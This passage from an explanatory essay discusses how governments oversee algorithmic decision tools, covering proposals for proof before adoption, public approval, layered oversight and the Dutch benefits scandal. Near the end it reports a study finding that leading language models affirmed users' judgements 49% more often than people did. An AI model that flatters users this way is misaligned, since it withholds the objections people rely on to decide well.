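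These roles require different things. An official who protects a claimant's dignity needs time to listen to her, but doesn't have to predict better than the tool. An engineer who takes over during a breakdown needs practice and a working off switch. A lawmaker who requires only "a human" may get somebody who can't fill either role. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, not just requiring that a person be part of it.

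In an article discussed on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue for human judges because the relationship between judge and defendant is "role-reversible". A judge could one day be a defendant under the same law. Their argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so evidence that a program predicts better can't refute it. It seems strongest for criminal punishment and weaker for a routine check of an address.

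None of these arguments justifies a reviewer who only signs off on the output. According to Sterz and colleagues, she can't be morally responsible for a decision if she lacks the knowledge or power to change it. Holding her responsible anyway would put her in a moral crumple zone. She also can't give honest reasons for an output she doesn't understand, and claimants who wrongly think somebody has listened to them may reasonably feel deceived.

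Another reply to Green is that many operators do use their power to disagree, as the Wisconsin judge and Allegheny's call workers did. Frequent overrides show that operators are exercising independent judgement, but they don't show whether that judgement is correct.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify a tool before using it. He doesn't want governments to remove people and let algorithms decide alone. His proposal would ban some uses. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It would judge trustworthiness from tests of the tool's accuracy and fairness, and from how open the developers are about how it works.

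| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or entirely the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the tool, the agency would also have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, then on the professionals who would use it. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring how people use it, for example by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group.

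This proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool, and would stop it from citing the mere presence of a human reviewer as evidence. But enough evidence is hard to get. In the interim data from Wisconsin, the rate of mistakes had a margin of error of about seven percentage points. To reduce that margin to two points, a court would need about 12 times as many cases, or more than 23,000. A small county would have to share a trial with others or rely on results from elsewhere, where judges may use the tool differently.

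Laboratory tests are faster but can miss the pressures that matter most. Volunteers don't have naviHealth's target or the Dutch tax authority's need to recover money, so they could do well in a test of a system that later fails at work. The agency should therefore test with realistic workloads and targets. It should also test how well its staff decide without the tool, because Green makes human decisions the default in most cases, but those decisions may be poor and nobody asked the officials to prove their accuracy before they started.

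### Public approval

Green proposes that an agency publish its written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. National agencies could instead publish proposals for public comment, as American agencies already do with new regulations.

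Publication alone might have changed the Dutch case, because a lawyer or journalist who read that the model used nationality as a risk factor could have objected years before the scandal broke. Majority approval is weaker protection. Amnesty International describes how Dutch politicians had made benefit fraud a prominent issue and repeatedly toughened the rules, so parliament might well have approved a strict system. The parents the system later harmed were disproportionately poor or from immigrant families, and few would probably have attended a consultation. Bans on certain uses would protect such groups better than a vote.

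### Several layers, and the people around them

Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, a person checks individual outputs. In *systemic* oversight, developers and others study many outputs together and change the tool or the way people use it. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces the law and contracts.

This division fits the Dutch failures well. A reviewer looking at one file could have recognised that a missing signature was harmless, but couldn't have seen the feedback loop. An analyst could have found the loop by comparing error rates in a random sample of applications. A compliance officer could have stopped the use of nationality without knowing anything about a particular family.

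Adding layers of oversight catches more mistakes only if the people in each layer have their own information and the power to act. The Dutch debt collectors relied on a label from colleagues without checking it, and the same can happen wherever one office assumes that another has done the checking. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Their framework comes from a seminar of specialists in several fields, and they haven't tested whether organisations that adopt it make fewer mistakes.

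Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that researchers pay too much attention to the reviewer and the machine, and too little to the people around them. Professionals develop judgement partly by arguing with colleagues. If a precise score or a fluent answer makes a case look settled, they may stop asking each other for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, so a professional who consults a model instead of a colleague may hear fewer objections.

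She also wants professionals to work with the developers of their tools. In Allegheny County, regular meetings between call workers and developers might have connected the workers' overrides to the missing data. Contact with affected people might also have helped. A Dutch parent who learned which document the authority thought was missing could have sent it.

Banks offers an argument rather than an experiment, and good working relationships are hard to write into law. But a regulator can require some of what makes them possible, such as time for staff to discuss difficult cases, a named developer who must answer error reports from staff, and a phone number where claimants can reach the person who decided their case.
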